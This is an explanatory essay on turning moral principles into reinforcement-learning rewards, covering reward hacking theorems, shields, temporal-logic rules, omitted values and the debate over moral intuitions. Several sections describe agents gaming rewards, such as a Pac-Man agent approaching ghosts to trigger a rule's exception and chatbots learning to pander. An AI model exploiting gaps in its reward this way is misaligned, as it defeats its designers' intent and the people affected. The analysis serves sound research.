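# Optimal and Human-Intuitive Strategies When AI Rewards Come from Formal Moral Specifications

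## How a moral rule becomes a reward, and why the best-scoring strategy can surprise people

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a number, called a reward, after each action and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. Engineers usually base the reward on success at a task, such as points in a video game, but they can also base it on conduct. A designer who thinks that an agent should maximise total welfare, or should never betray someone who has cooperated with it, can write that principle as a formula and compute the reward from it. Such a formula is a formal moral specification, meaning a moral principle stated precisely enough for a computer to score behaviour by it.

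A designer who works this way defines how the agent's behaviour is scored and lets the agent work out what to do. The agent may settle on behaviour that the people around it would never have chosen, and sometimes on behaviour they refuse to accept.

### Reward, policy and optimal strategy

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, explains the basic vocabulary with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature. The available actions are turning the heater on and turning it off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, for instance "heater on below 70°F, off otherwise"; strategy is another word for the same thing. The value of a policy is the total reward that it earns on average:

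J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over chance events, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The optimal strategy is the one with the greatest J(π). It is optimal only for the reward actually in use, so it may not be a good strategy. If an engineer carelessly gave the thermostat a reward of 1 for any temperature above 60°F, leaving the heater on all summer would be optimal.

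The thermostat's reward is a line of code. A specification-derived reward works the same way: the computer calculates it directly from what happened, and nobody rates the behaviour. The usual alternative is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which engineers developed for goals that they could not put into a formula. Lambert describes three steps. Engineers train a language model to answer questions. They then show people pairs of answers, record which answer each person prefers, and fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices. Finally they train the language model by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score as the reward. The fitting normally relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, an old statistical model of comparisons:

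P(people prefer A to B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) )

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the formula predicts that people pick A about 73% of the time. With a two-point lead, the prediction rises to about 88%. Engineers adjust the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible under the formula. Only the gaps between scores matter, so a learned reward of this kind has no natural zero. Its scores rank the answers in a pair but don't show whether both are good or both are bad.

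Developers of language models now use both sources of reward. Besides RLHF, Lambert lists training on verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct. A moral specification applies a similar method to moral questions, on which people disagree far more.

That disagreement remains when engineers turn to human comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, cautions that people make these comparisons under instructions and time pressure, that two reasonable annotators may differ, and that a labeller may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Combining many people's choices in one model also requires some way to decide how much each person's preferences count. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that pooled comparisons can behave like a hidden social welfare function, a rule for combining different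 people's interests into one score. A learned reward therefore also contains a moral rule, though an unwritten one that depends on whom the engineers sampled and how they fitted the model.

### Four ways to write the rule

The formulas are easiest to compare on a small game. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) sets out several of them for the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the paper's version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1.

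A utilitarian reward is a welfare sum:

R = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

Each u is one person's gain. Two cooperators produce 6 points between them, a cooperator and a defector produce 5, and two defectors produce 4, so cooperating adds a point to the total whatever the partner does. The optimal strategy is therefore to cooperate in every round, even against a partner who always defects, for 1 point per round to the partner's 4. Many people would call that being a pushover. Other outcome-based rewards replace the sum with the lowest payoff, or with a measure of equality, 1 − |u₁ − u₂| / (u₁ + u₂). The equality measure gives two players with 2 points each the same score as two players with 3 points each.

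A norm penalty depends on the act:

R = −ξ if the agent defects against a partner who has just cooperated; R = 0 otherwise

The Greek letter ξ (xi) stands for the size of the penalty. Defecting against a defector brings no penalty under this reward. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) generalises the idea with a logic program that works out what a whole system of norms requires in each state, and subtracts a fixed amount if and only if the agent's action breaks them. When the agent also earns a reward for its ordinary task, the gain from breaking a norm can exceed the penalty. For example, defecting against a cooperator earns 4 points instead of 3, so if ξ is half a point, the agent still earns half a point more in that round by defecting.

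A hard constraint takes actions away and sets no price on them:

choose the π with the greatest J(π), using only actions in P(s)

P(s) is the set of permitted actions in state s. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes the aim as finding the policy with the highest utility among those that satisfy ethical and social norms. A common tool is a shield, a program that screens the agent's actions before they take effect. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the software computes the risk of every action in every state and gives the agent a mask at each step that marks each action as allowed or blocked. A simulated agent on slippery ground near lava therefore never carries out a move that the shield rates as unsafe.

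*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) applies shields to moral duties. The simulated agent delivers a package across a narrow bridge, where it can knock people into the river and where people sometimes fall in on their own. A shield can enforce the duty not to push anyone. The duty to rescue requires a sequence of actions, so Dargasz has the agent learn it as a separate task. Constraints can also rule out every available action. Tennant and colleagues describe a "normative supervisor", a logic program that removes forbidden actions from the agent's list and falls back on a less strict list when no action complies fully.

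Some duties concern the order of events over time. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about whole histories, can express them. Dargasz's two duties could read:

G(not push) and G(drowning → F rescue)

G means "always" and F means "eventually", so the formula requires that the agent never push anyone and that whenever someone is drowning, a rescue follow at some later point. The second requirement is defective because "eventually" sets no deadline, and people in Dargasz's river drown after a short time.

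In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) have an outside authority impose temporal-logic rules on a learning agent. The authority may describe the world in quite different terms from the agent's. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) prove that their shield allows every safe policy and no unsafe one. A policy is safe here if it satisfies the given formula with at least a chosen probability, even in the worst case among the environments under consideration. The guarantee applies to the formula as written, even if it omits a deadline.

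### Reasons for and against writing the rule down

Tennant and colleagues place methods for building morality into machines on a continuum. At the top-down end, experts fix explicit rules in advance. At the bottom-up end, the machine infers values from human behaviour or ratings, as in RLHF, without any stated principle. Specification-derived rewards belong in between, because the principle is explicit but the agent learns from experience how to satisfy it. A normative supervisor is nearer the top-down end. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which language models judge answers against written principles, is nearer the bottom-up end, because people can read the principles but can hardly interpret how the trained model has learned them.

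Designers can translate a moral framework directly into a formula that regulators can inspect and critics can dispute. A designer who wants a different balance can change a term. RLHF doesn't allow such direct adjustment, and Tennant and colleagues count its lack of transparency and control among its core disadvantages. A formula also avoids the expense of collecting human comparisons, since it can score each new action with a calculation. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method preceded ChatGPT's, used a reward model trained on comparisons for 33,000 prompts.

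The rule is transparent, but an inspector who has read every line of it may still not foresee which policy scores best under it.

Tennant and colleagues argue against written rules using Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot must not harm a human being. No one has managed to define harm for a robot that works in open-ended settings, because harm means such different things in different places. Written rules also leave out preferences that people hold but can't state. Rules can also conflict. In one of Asimov's stories, a robot finds that moving either way risks breaking a law, so it stands still while its human colleagues are in danger. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, adds that purely rule-based reasoning often works poorly in large, uncertain environments, where the consequences of an action are unclear and every option may break some rule.

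Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, argue that rules are brittle when circumstances are ambiguous or change, and that a single reward number merges several moral considerations and hides the trade-offs between them. A designer has no common scale for adding welfare to fairness. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, compare the danger of a misspecified goal to the story of King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he asked for. They warn that even with a single person whose preferences are clear and fixed, a subtle error in the specification can produce unacceptable results once a system optimises the specification literally.

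Only some of these objections to written rules favour human feedback. Song and colleagues note that a chatbot trained on users' approval can learn to pander to their opinions. Tennant and colleagues conclude that RLHF has solved neither reward hacking nor misspecification, and they recommend hybrid methods that draw on both ends of the continuum.

### How the optimum can depart from what people expect

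An optimal strategy can surprise people for four quite different reasons, and each calls for a different response.

The best-scoring strategy may exploit a gap in the rule, so that the agent scores well through behaviour that defeats the purpose of the reward. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected machine behaviour, divides it into cases where the scoring is wrong and cases where the scoring is reasonable but a glitch or omission in the environment lets the agent bypass the challenge. Researchers have also proved theorems about when a reward can be hacked at all.

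Moral rules have their own version of this, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. In a variant of the game Pac-Man, a "vegan" Pac-Man may not eat ghosts, except that it may eat an orange ghost next to it to protect itself. Eating ghosts still earns points, so the reward favours walking up to orange ghosts to make the exception apply, then eating them without breaking the rule. Alcaraz compares this with the rise in dog adoptions during the COVID-19 lockdowns, which observers attributed partly to people wanting a permitted reason to go outside. Walking a dog could defeat the purpose of the lockdown rule if the person got the dog for that reason, but not if they already had one or wanted one anyway. When a strategy exploits a gap in a rule, the designer is usually unhappy with the result too, and the remedy is to fix the rule.

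Other strategies look wrong but turn out to be welcome. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol at Go. Its 37th move in the second game was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, recalls that players learn from an early age to make this move only on the third or fourth line. He says some people thought the operator had put the stone in the wrong place. Marc Lanctot, who watched from DeepMind's London office, remembers the commentator there falling silent and colleagues spending the next hour or two trying to work out the plan. AlphaGo won the game. The move is now part of ordinary Go knowledge, and later research found that human players had improved by learning from such programs.

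Something similar happened in poker after the program Libratus beat leading professionals in 2017. With $100 in the pot, a human player would typically bet between $25 and $100, but Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. Noam Brown, who led the project, explains that strong players had long ignored such overbets because they associated them with bad players who went all-in for no reason. Their intuition was reasonable given what they had seen, but they had never seen the bet made well. High-stakes players have since adopted it.

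Surprising strategies are easier to accept in both games than in moral problems. Go players agree that the aim is to win, and the final position shows who has won, so there was nothing left to dispute once the move had worked. A high score on a welfare formula cannot persuade people that a strategy is good if they doubt the formula.

A strategy's success may also depend on how other people behave. In 2022 Meta's program Diplodocus played a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players may not talk to one another. As Germany, traditionally a land power, it built fleets and sent them to Scandinavia, which left its western border weak. The expert player Markus Zijlstra told Dharna and colleagues that this worked extremely well because most opponents playing France saw no threat in a German navy and did not attack. The plan was good on average but left Germany little margin if France did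 attack. Zijlstra suspects that experienced players would improve their average results by copying it, but he still does not play the full opening, which feels "uncomfortably committal".

The same dependence affects moral rewards. A designer who expects the welfare sum in the Prisoner's Dilemma to deliver 6 points a round is assuming that the partner cooperates. If the partner defects, the agent's strategy stays the same, but the total falls to 5 and the agent gets only 1 point. The designer has to find out how real partners behave, including once they know what the agent will do, because inspecting the formula will not reveal the problem.

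The remaining possibility is that the agent follows the rule, the rule means what its author intended, and people still reject the result. In an invented example, a nurse has 12 hours to divide among three patients. Two live nearby, and each gains 3 units of health per hour of care. The third lives far away and gains only 1 unit per hour, because travel takes up part of the visit. Three rotas are possible, and each would be accepted by a different share of the stakeholders, meaning everyone who owns the scheduling agent, uses it or is affected by its decisions.

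| Rota | Hours for the two near patients | Hours for the distant patient | Units of health | Stakeholders who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near only | 12 | 0 | 36 | 20% |
| Two hours to the distant patient | 10 | 2 | 32 | 80% |
| Equal shares | 8 | 4 | 28 | 90% |

An agent trained on the welfare sum picks "near only", the rota that people like least. It is following the formula, not exploiting a loophole, because every hour the nurse spends on the distant patient means 2 fewer units of health. Song and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification meets the needs of users and society. The rota passes verification but, on these figures, fails validation.

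Whether the formula contains a gap depends on what its author meant. If the author wanted as much health as possible on the condition that nobody went without care, the formula is missing that condition, and the author can add it. If the author meant only total health, the formula needs no repair, and either the principle has to change or the objectors have to accept it.

The example also shows that a strategy can be intuitive without being acceptable. A strategy is intuitive if people would choose it themselves, expect it or readily understand it, and acceptable if stakeholders would allow it once they know what it does. Move 37 baffled experts, who then adopted it. With "near only", anyone can quickly see why a scheduler would send the nurse where an hour does the most good, yet four in five stakeholders still refuse. Explaining the rota more clearly would change little, because they already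 understand it.

Moving from "near only" to two hours for the distant patient loses 4 units of health, about 11% of the maximum, and raises acceptance by 60 percentage points. Moving on to equal shares loses another 4 units but raises acceptance by only 10 points more. These gains don't affect the agent's choice because the welfare sum has no term for acceptance, so it would choose the same rota even if the 20% were zero.

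## What mathematics says about optimising a written moral rule

The welfare sum in the nurse example ranked the three rotas in the opposite order from the stakeholders. Several theorems limit how far a better formula can prevent such clashes. Some concern formulas that differ from what people value, and others concern moral demands that a formula of the usual kind cannot express.

### When two rewards disagree

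Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward, which captures what people want, with a proxy, the stand-in that the agent actually maximises. They call the pair hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁ and J₂ are the average totals under the two rewards, so switching from π to π′ raises one total and lowers the other. If a pair of rewards is unhackable, an agent that improves its proxy score never lowers the true score.

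Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 point for each clean room. Suppose the designer uses a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is unhackable, because no choice of rooms earns more proxy points while leaving fewer rooms clean. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns 1 point and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, so the robot scores higher by leaving fewer rooms clean. A proxy can also fail by ignoring differences in importance. Giving equal points for every room is safe if the attic is really worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

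The safe cases require the robot to either always clean a given room or never clean it. If it can choose at random, the first safe pair becomes hackable. One policy always cleans only the kitchen, for 0 proxy points and 1 true point. Another flips a coin, cleaning only the attic on heads and nothing on tails, which averages half a point on both measures. The coin-flipping policy therefore has a higher proxy score but a lower true score.

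Skalse and colleagues prove that every pair of rewards is hackable over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, unless the two rewards are equivalent or at least one is trivial. Equivalent rewards rank all policies identically, and a trivial reward gives every policy the same score. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current step.

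The argument is simplest for an agent that can choose a policy at random before it starts. Suppose that two non-trivial rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders. Then they share a best policy and a worst policy. Let the agent follow the best one with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both totals rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum, so any other policy ties with this lottery at some value of λ under each reward. If the two values differed, say 0.6 under the first reward and 0.4 under the second, a lottery with λ = 0.5 would score below the policy on the first reward and above it on the second, contradicting the assumption. The two values must therefore match for every policy, so the rewards rank all policies identically. A separate geometric proof covers agents that make a fresh random choice in each state.

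For any finite list of policies, every reward has some non-trivial, non-equivalent partner with which it is unhackable. Looking only at policies that score close to the maximum, or only at policies that rarely act at random, doesn't guarantee such a partner. A proof in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the finite case by comparing just two policies, the trained one and a reference policy.

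For moral rules, the theorem means that a formula for one narrow principle will disagree somewhere with any broader set of values. But the definition counts every disagreement, however small. If a formula's score is within ε of the true value for every policy, maximising it loses at most 2ε of true value, because the score can be at most ε too high for the chosen policy and ε too low for the best one. Maximising a health formula that is never wrong by more than 1 unit therefore loses at most 2 units, even if the formula is hackable. The definition also counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true score, which training is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

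### What happens to a value that the rule omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what an agent does to things that people value but the rule leaves out. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and always want more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, and the agent's reward depends on only some of them. They prove that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the agent could still increase its reward by reducing an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise a rewarded one.

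One example of the model is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best arrangement gives 5 to each, for a total of 20. If the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure, the optimal strategy gives about 7.1 to each and nothing to diversity or well-being, for a total of about 14.1. In the paper's simulation, true value rises at first, levels off and then falls, so a designer who checked only the early results would have seen an improvement.

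The minimum may not be a disaster, however. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the damage can grow without limit, but their proof requires that any change to the world, pushed far enough, becomes impossible or undesirable, and that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the philosophical paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that many values cannot fall below a certain level, which limits the damage. The first condition also excludes any measure of value with a worst possible level, although optimisation can clearly do harm under such measures too.

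Neth's example has two values, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below zero. The limit on resources is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

and the true value is x + y. An agent that maximises happiness alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. If the world started with 3 of each, its total value has fallen from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, the total has risen from 4 to 4.25, although a balanced agent could have reached about 6.6.

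Neth therefore proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than today. Under this condition, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. Designers can put this condition to stakeholders by asking whether they would prefer the present arrangement to one in which the distant patient got no care, however much the change improved health elsewhere.

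Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, in their model, the process converges on the best achievable state if the agent holds the omitted attributes constant and a person regularly replaces the formula with one that counts different attributes. Neth replies that this requires people to measure attributes that they left out because they could not measure them.

### Rules that include everything but get the weights wrong

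Listing every value does not guarantee a good outcome either. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study formulas that include every attribute people care about and give a higher score for more of each. Assuming that the achievable amounts of each attribute are limited, they prove that for every state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, some formula of this kind drives the agent towards that state. In their example, a restaurant agent's reward counts both meals served and customer satisfaction. With some weights, the agent buys the cheapest ingredients, serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely.

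A formula may also be accurate in most situations and fail badly in one. Cross and colleagues describe an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the setting valued at 0 makes two trains crash. The agent's formula matches the first three values but assigns 1 to the crash, so the agent chooses the crash. An inspector who tested one setting at random would have a three in four chance of finding the formula correct. The 2ε bound gives no useful guarantee here because it depends on the formula's largest error, which in this case is as large as it could be.

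A more capable agent is more likely to find such an error. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study fixed rewards that score only outcomes, which include a welfare sum but not a penalty attached to an act. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent performs worse than a safety threshold, which they set no higher than the performance of an untrained agent. For example, an agent that made random changes to an electricity grid's software could do little damage, because engineers would probably reject them. To prevent a capable agent from causing a catastrophe, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about people's preferences. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount both prevents the catastrophe and produces useful results.

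*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) constructs a simple case in which a reward only slightly confuses what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to it, yet optimising that reward gives poor results when measured by the true reward. For instance, a scheduler rewarded for visits as well as for health might break the nurse's day into many short, useless visits.

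### Acceptable behaviour that no step-by-step reward can express

In the cases so far, the designer chose the wrong formula, but for some demands no right formula exists. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider a designer who knows exactly which policies are acceptable and wants a reward that gives all of them the top score and every other policy a lower one. A Markov reward depends only on the present step, such as the current state and action, and not on earlier steps. They prove that for some sets of acceptable policies, no Markov reward meets this requirement.

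Their simplest counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent must take each action in exactly one state. Taking turns is an example. Suppose an agent decides which of two workers, Ana or Ben, gets each day of the weekend off, and any policy that gives each of them one day is acceptable. The designer sets four rewards: a for giving Ana Saturday, b for giving Ben Saturday, c for giving Ana Sunday and d for giving Ben Sunday.

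| Saturday off | Sunday off | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben | Yes | a + d |
| Ben | Ana | Yes | b + c |
| Ana | Ana | No | a + c |
| Ben | Ben | No | b + d |

The scores of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the scores of the two unacceptable ones. No choice of numbers can therefore make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones. If the acceptable policies tie for the top score, the unacceptable ones also get that score.

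The designer could get round this by recording in the state who had Saturday off and making Sunday's reward depend on it. Abel and colleagues leave such history-based rewards out of their analysis, partly because learning becomes much harder as the history grows. The designer could also use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that any set of deterministic policies, meaning policies that never act at random, can be picked out by some collection of step-by-step rewards. Here, one reward could count Ana's days off and another Ben's, with a minimum of one for each.

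Abel and colleagues found that such cases are not rare. They generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets at a time. In nearly every condition, some sets had no suitable reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Under moral demands for consistency, very different policies are often acceptable but mixtures of them are not. For example, an official may be strict with everyone or lenient with everyone, but not strict with some and lenient with others.

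If designers can fully describe a finite environment, an efficient algorithm either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. But even when a demand has a suitable reward in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both. A designer who doesn't know where the agent will operate may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward.

Rewards also cannot distinguish two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches, a limitation that *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses as well. This makes no difference to the rota, but it would matter to someone who judges an agent partly by what it would do in situations that never arise.

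### Weighted sums and limits on each episode

Designers who want to balance two values usually add them together with weights. For the nurse, they could add w points for each hour spent with the distant patient:

R = units of health + w × hours for the distant patient

"Near only" then scores 36, the compromise scores 32 + 2w, and equal shares score 28 + 4w. "Near only" wins when w is below 2, equal shares win when w is above 2, and all three rotas tie at 36 when w is exactly 2. The compromise, which 80% of stakeholders accept, never wins outright, and it would not tie if it produced 31 units of health instead of 32.

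A weighted sum can miss some achievable compromises for a geometric reason. If each achievable policy is plotted as a point, with health on one axis and hours for the distant patient on the other, the convex hull is the shape inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. A weighted sum always selects a point on the edge of this shape, so it misses any compromise in a dent, where the outermost points fall short of the band. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) note in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* that some formulas that are not weighted sums can reach these points.

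An agent could also match the compromise's averages, 32 units of health and 2 hours for the distant patient, by alternating daily between "near only" and equal shares. The distant patient would then get no care every other day. Any weighted sum would be the same for both approaches because it depends only on averages.

Singh and colleagues raise the same problem for violations of a moral rule. An episode is one complete run of a task, such as a day's work or one game. Suppose one agent commits one violation in every episode, while another commits ten in every tenth episode and none in the rest. The designer subtracts 10 points for each violation.

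| | One violation every episode | Ten violations every tenth episode |
|---|---|---|
| Average violations per episode | 1 | 1 |
| Average penalty | −10 | −10 |
| Episodes with at most one violation | 100% | 90% |
| Episodes with no violations | 0% | 90% |
| Violations in the worst tenth of episodes | 1 | 10 |

If both agents earn the same reward for their ordinary task, no weight on violations can distinguish them. Capping the average at one violation per episode doesn't distinguish them either, because both meet the cap.

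The designer has to apply the limit within each episode, before taking the average. Let G stand for an episode's totals and u for the function that scores them. The two orders of calculation are

u( E[G] ) and E[ u(G) ]

Suppose u gives 1 for an episode with at most one violation and 0 otherwise. Applying u to each agent's average number of violations per episode gives both agents 1. Applying u to each episode and then averaging the results gives 1 to the agent with steady violations and 0.9 to the other. The two calculations always agree when u is a weighted sum, so changing the weights cannot help.

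Singh and colleagues prefer limits on each episode because good behaviour in one episode does not undo the harm done to a creature in another. Which agent is better still depends on the moral rule. The steady agent does better under a limit of one violation, but the other agent does better under a rule against any violation, because it obeys that rule in nine episodes out of ten. With a limit on each episode, the agent also needs a count of its violations so far, so Singh and colleagues supply a running total in their experiments with the survival game Craftax.

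### Rules about what happens when

Temporal logic deals with histories directly. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* gives the example of a home-care robot that helps an elderly person shower, makes breakfast and reminds the person to take medication. A reward for speed would favour whichever order was quickest. People, however, expect breakfast to follow the shower on most days, and medication to follow breakfast except on fasting days. A logical formula can state the required order, and it can add deadlines. The rescue duty from Dargasz's river, which had none, could become

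G(drowning → F≤5 rescue)

Whenever someone is drowning, a rescue must now follow within five steps.

The home-care paper's algorithm searches for the highest-scoring policy that obeys such a rule, but it is only guaranteed to reach a local optimum, a policy that small changes cannot improve. A very different policy might obey the rule and score higher.

Learning to follow such rules by trial and error is harder still. Researchers would like a guarantee that the agent will very probably have a policy close to the best one after a number of trials they can calculate in advance. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that such a guarantee is possible only for formulas whose truth is always settled within a fixed number of steps. This includes "push nobody in the first 100 steps" but excludes "never push anybody" and "eventually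 rescue".

Suppose a robot must keep crossing a bridge for ever without knocking anyone into the river. One route is safe, and the other causes an accident once in a million crossings on average. After 1,000 trial crossings on each route, there is a 99.9% chance that the robot has seen no accidents, so the routes look the same. Yet over endless crossings the second route is certain to cause an accident, so its chance of keeping the rule is zero, compared with 100% for the safe route. More trials would reveal this hazard but could still miss a smaller one, so no fixed number is enough for every environment. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) contains a proof along these lines for safety rules in general. If the robot had to make only 100 crossings, the second route would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident, and choosing it by mistake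 would barely reduce the chance of keeping the rule.

Agents may still learn these rules well in practice, and researchers have found other guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) gives a guarantee that holds in the limit of indefinite training. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) gives one for temporal logic, but the impossibility results imply that the number of trials must depend on more than the size of the environment and the accuracy required. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) identifies a class of objectives that agents can learn with a guarantee. Designers can also add a time limit to the rule, but "push nobody during this shift" requires less than "never push anybody".

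### Who is mistaken, and how often

The theorems about hackable rewards and omitted values assume that the true reward is already known, but nobody knows it for a disputed moral question. The definition of hackability is also symmetrical, so swapping the two rewards doesn't change whether the pair is hackable. If a welfare formula and the stakeholders' preferences form a hackable pair, that alone is no reason to treat the formula as the faulty one.

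Suppose some residents object to a new rota because the nurse no longer visits their street before a poorer one. A mathematician could treat their priority over the poorer street as a value that the formula omits. The theorem would then correctly predict that the agent reduces this priority to the minimum, but many people would consider that an improvement.

The theorems also don't establish how often the worst case occurs. Cross and colleagues prove that disastrous formulas exist, but estimating their probability would require assumptions about which formulas training tends to produce. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable pair need not lead to hacking in practice. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who wrote proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. Those settings were not a random sample of moral rules, so the experiments show that hacking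 is a practical problem but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

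## Arguments over whether the rule or the intuition should give way

When four in five stakeholders reject the rota that a welfare formula ranks highest, either the formula or their reaction may be mistaken. Philosophers face the same choice when they test moral theories. Critics of utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most welfare, often describe cases in which following it seems plainly wrong. In one example, a sheriff can stop a mob from lynching half a dozen innocent people by framing one innocent man. If framing him is wrong, a theory that requires it must be false. A utilitarian can reply that the theory is right and the reaction is mistaken.

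### Explaining an intuition away

In this debate, an intuition is a moral judgement that people make immediately, without working through reasons. In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) argues that some intuitions are too unreliable to count against a principle. The main example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people approve of a bystander throwing a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. But most disapprove of the bystander pushing a large stranger off a footbridge into its path, even when that is the only way to stop it and, as with the switch, one person dies and five survive.

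Philosophers have looked for a principle that justifies treating the cases differently. One candidate is that pushing the stranger uses him as a means to save the others, while throwing the switch uses no one. But in a variant of the switch case, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits a large person lying on the loop. Throwing the switch then uses that person as a means too, yet most people still approve.

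The psychologist Joshua Greene looked for the cause of the two reactions instead of a justification. In brain-imaging experiments, regions associated with emotion were more active when people considered "personal" harms such as pushing than when they considered throwing a switch. Singer adds an evolutionary explanation. For most of human history people could hurt one another only at close range, so humans evolved a strong aversion to hitting and pushing but none to switches. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, a critique of this reasoning, sets out its best version in steps, roughly as follows:

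1. The emotional reaction against pushing depends on features that make a harm personal, such as physical contact.
2. These features are morally irrelevant.
3. The reaction therefore depends on something morally irrelevant.
4. Intuitions of this kind therefore have no force against a principle such as saving the most lives.

Arguments of this form are called debunking arguments. *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* uses an invented friend, Alice, to show how an observer could detect a hidden influence on someone's judgements. Alice praises the people she dates for their wit or kindness, but after scores of dates she has liked everyone over six foot four and nobody shorter. The observer needs to find a factor that predicts her judgements and show that it has little to do with the reasons she gives. Greene thinks distance has a similar influence on judgements about charity. People feel bound to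 rescue a child drowning in front of them but feel much less for starving children on the other side of the world, and some philosophers have built theories of duty that happen to match these feelings.

A designer could run the same check on the nurse rota by telling some stakeholders that the third patient lives nearby but has an illness that responds slowly to treatment. If they no longer objected to leaving that patient without care, the original objection must have depended on distance or travel. The designer would still have to judge whether that was a bad reason. Distance also has the opposite effect from the one in Greene's charity example, because the objectors are defending the patient who lives far away. If they object simply because they think nobody should go without care, the debunking argument gives no reason to ignore them.

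Berker's main objection is that the argument itself relies on an intuition, that physical contact is morally irrelevant. Singer and Greene accept that no brain scan can show this, but Berker concludes that the neuroscience then adds nothing to the argument. Anyone who thinks contact doesn't matter can discount judgements that depend on it, whichever part of the brain produces them. It is also unclear whether contact explains the judgements. In a case invented by the philosopher Frances Kamm, five people sit on a giant turntable in the trolley's path. Pushing the turntable swings them to safety but crushes a bystander. Kamm judges this permissible, although it is as close and physical as pushing someone off a bridge.

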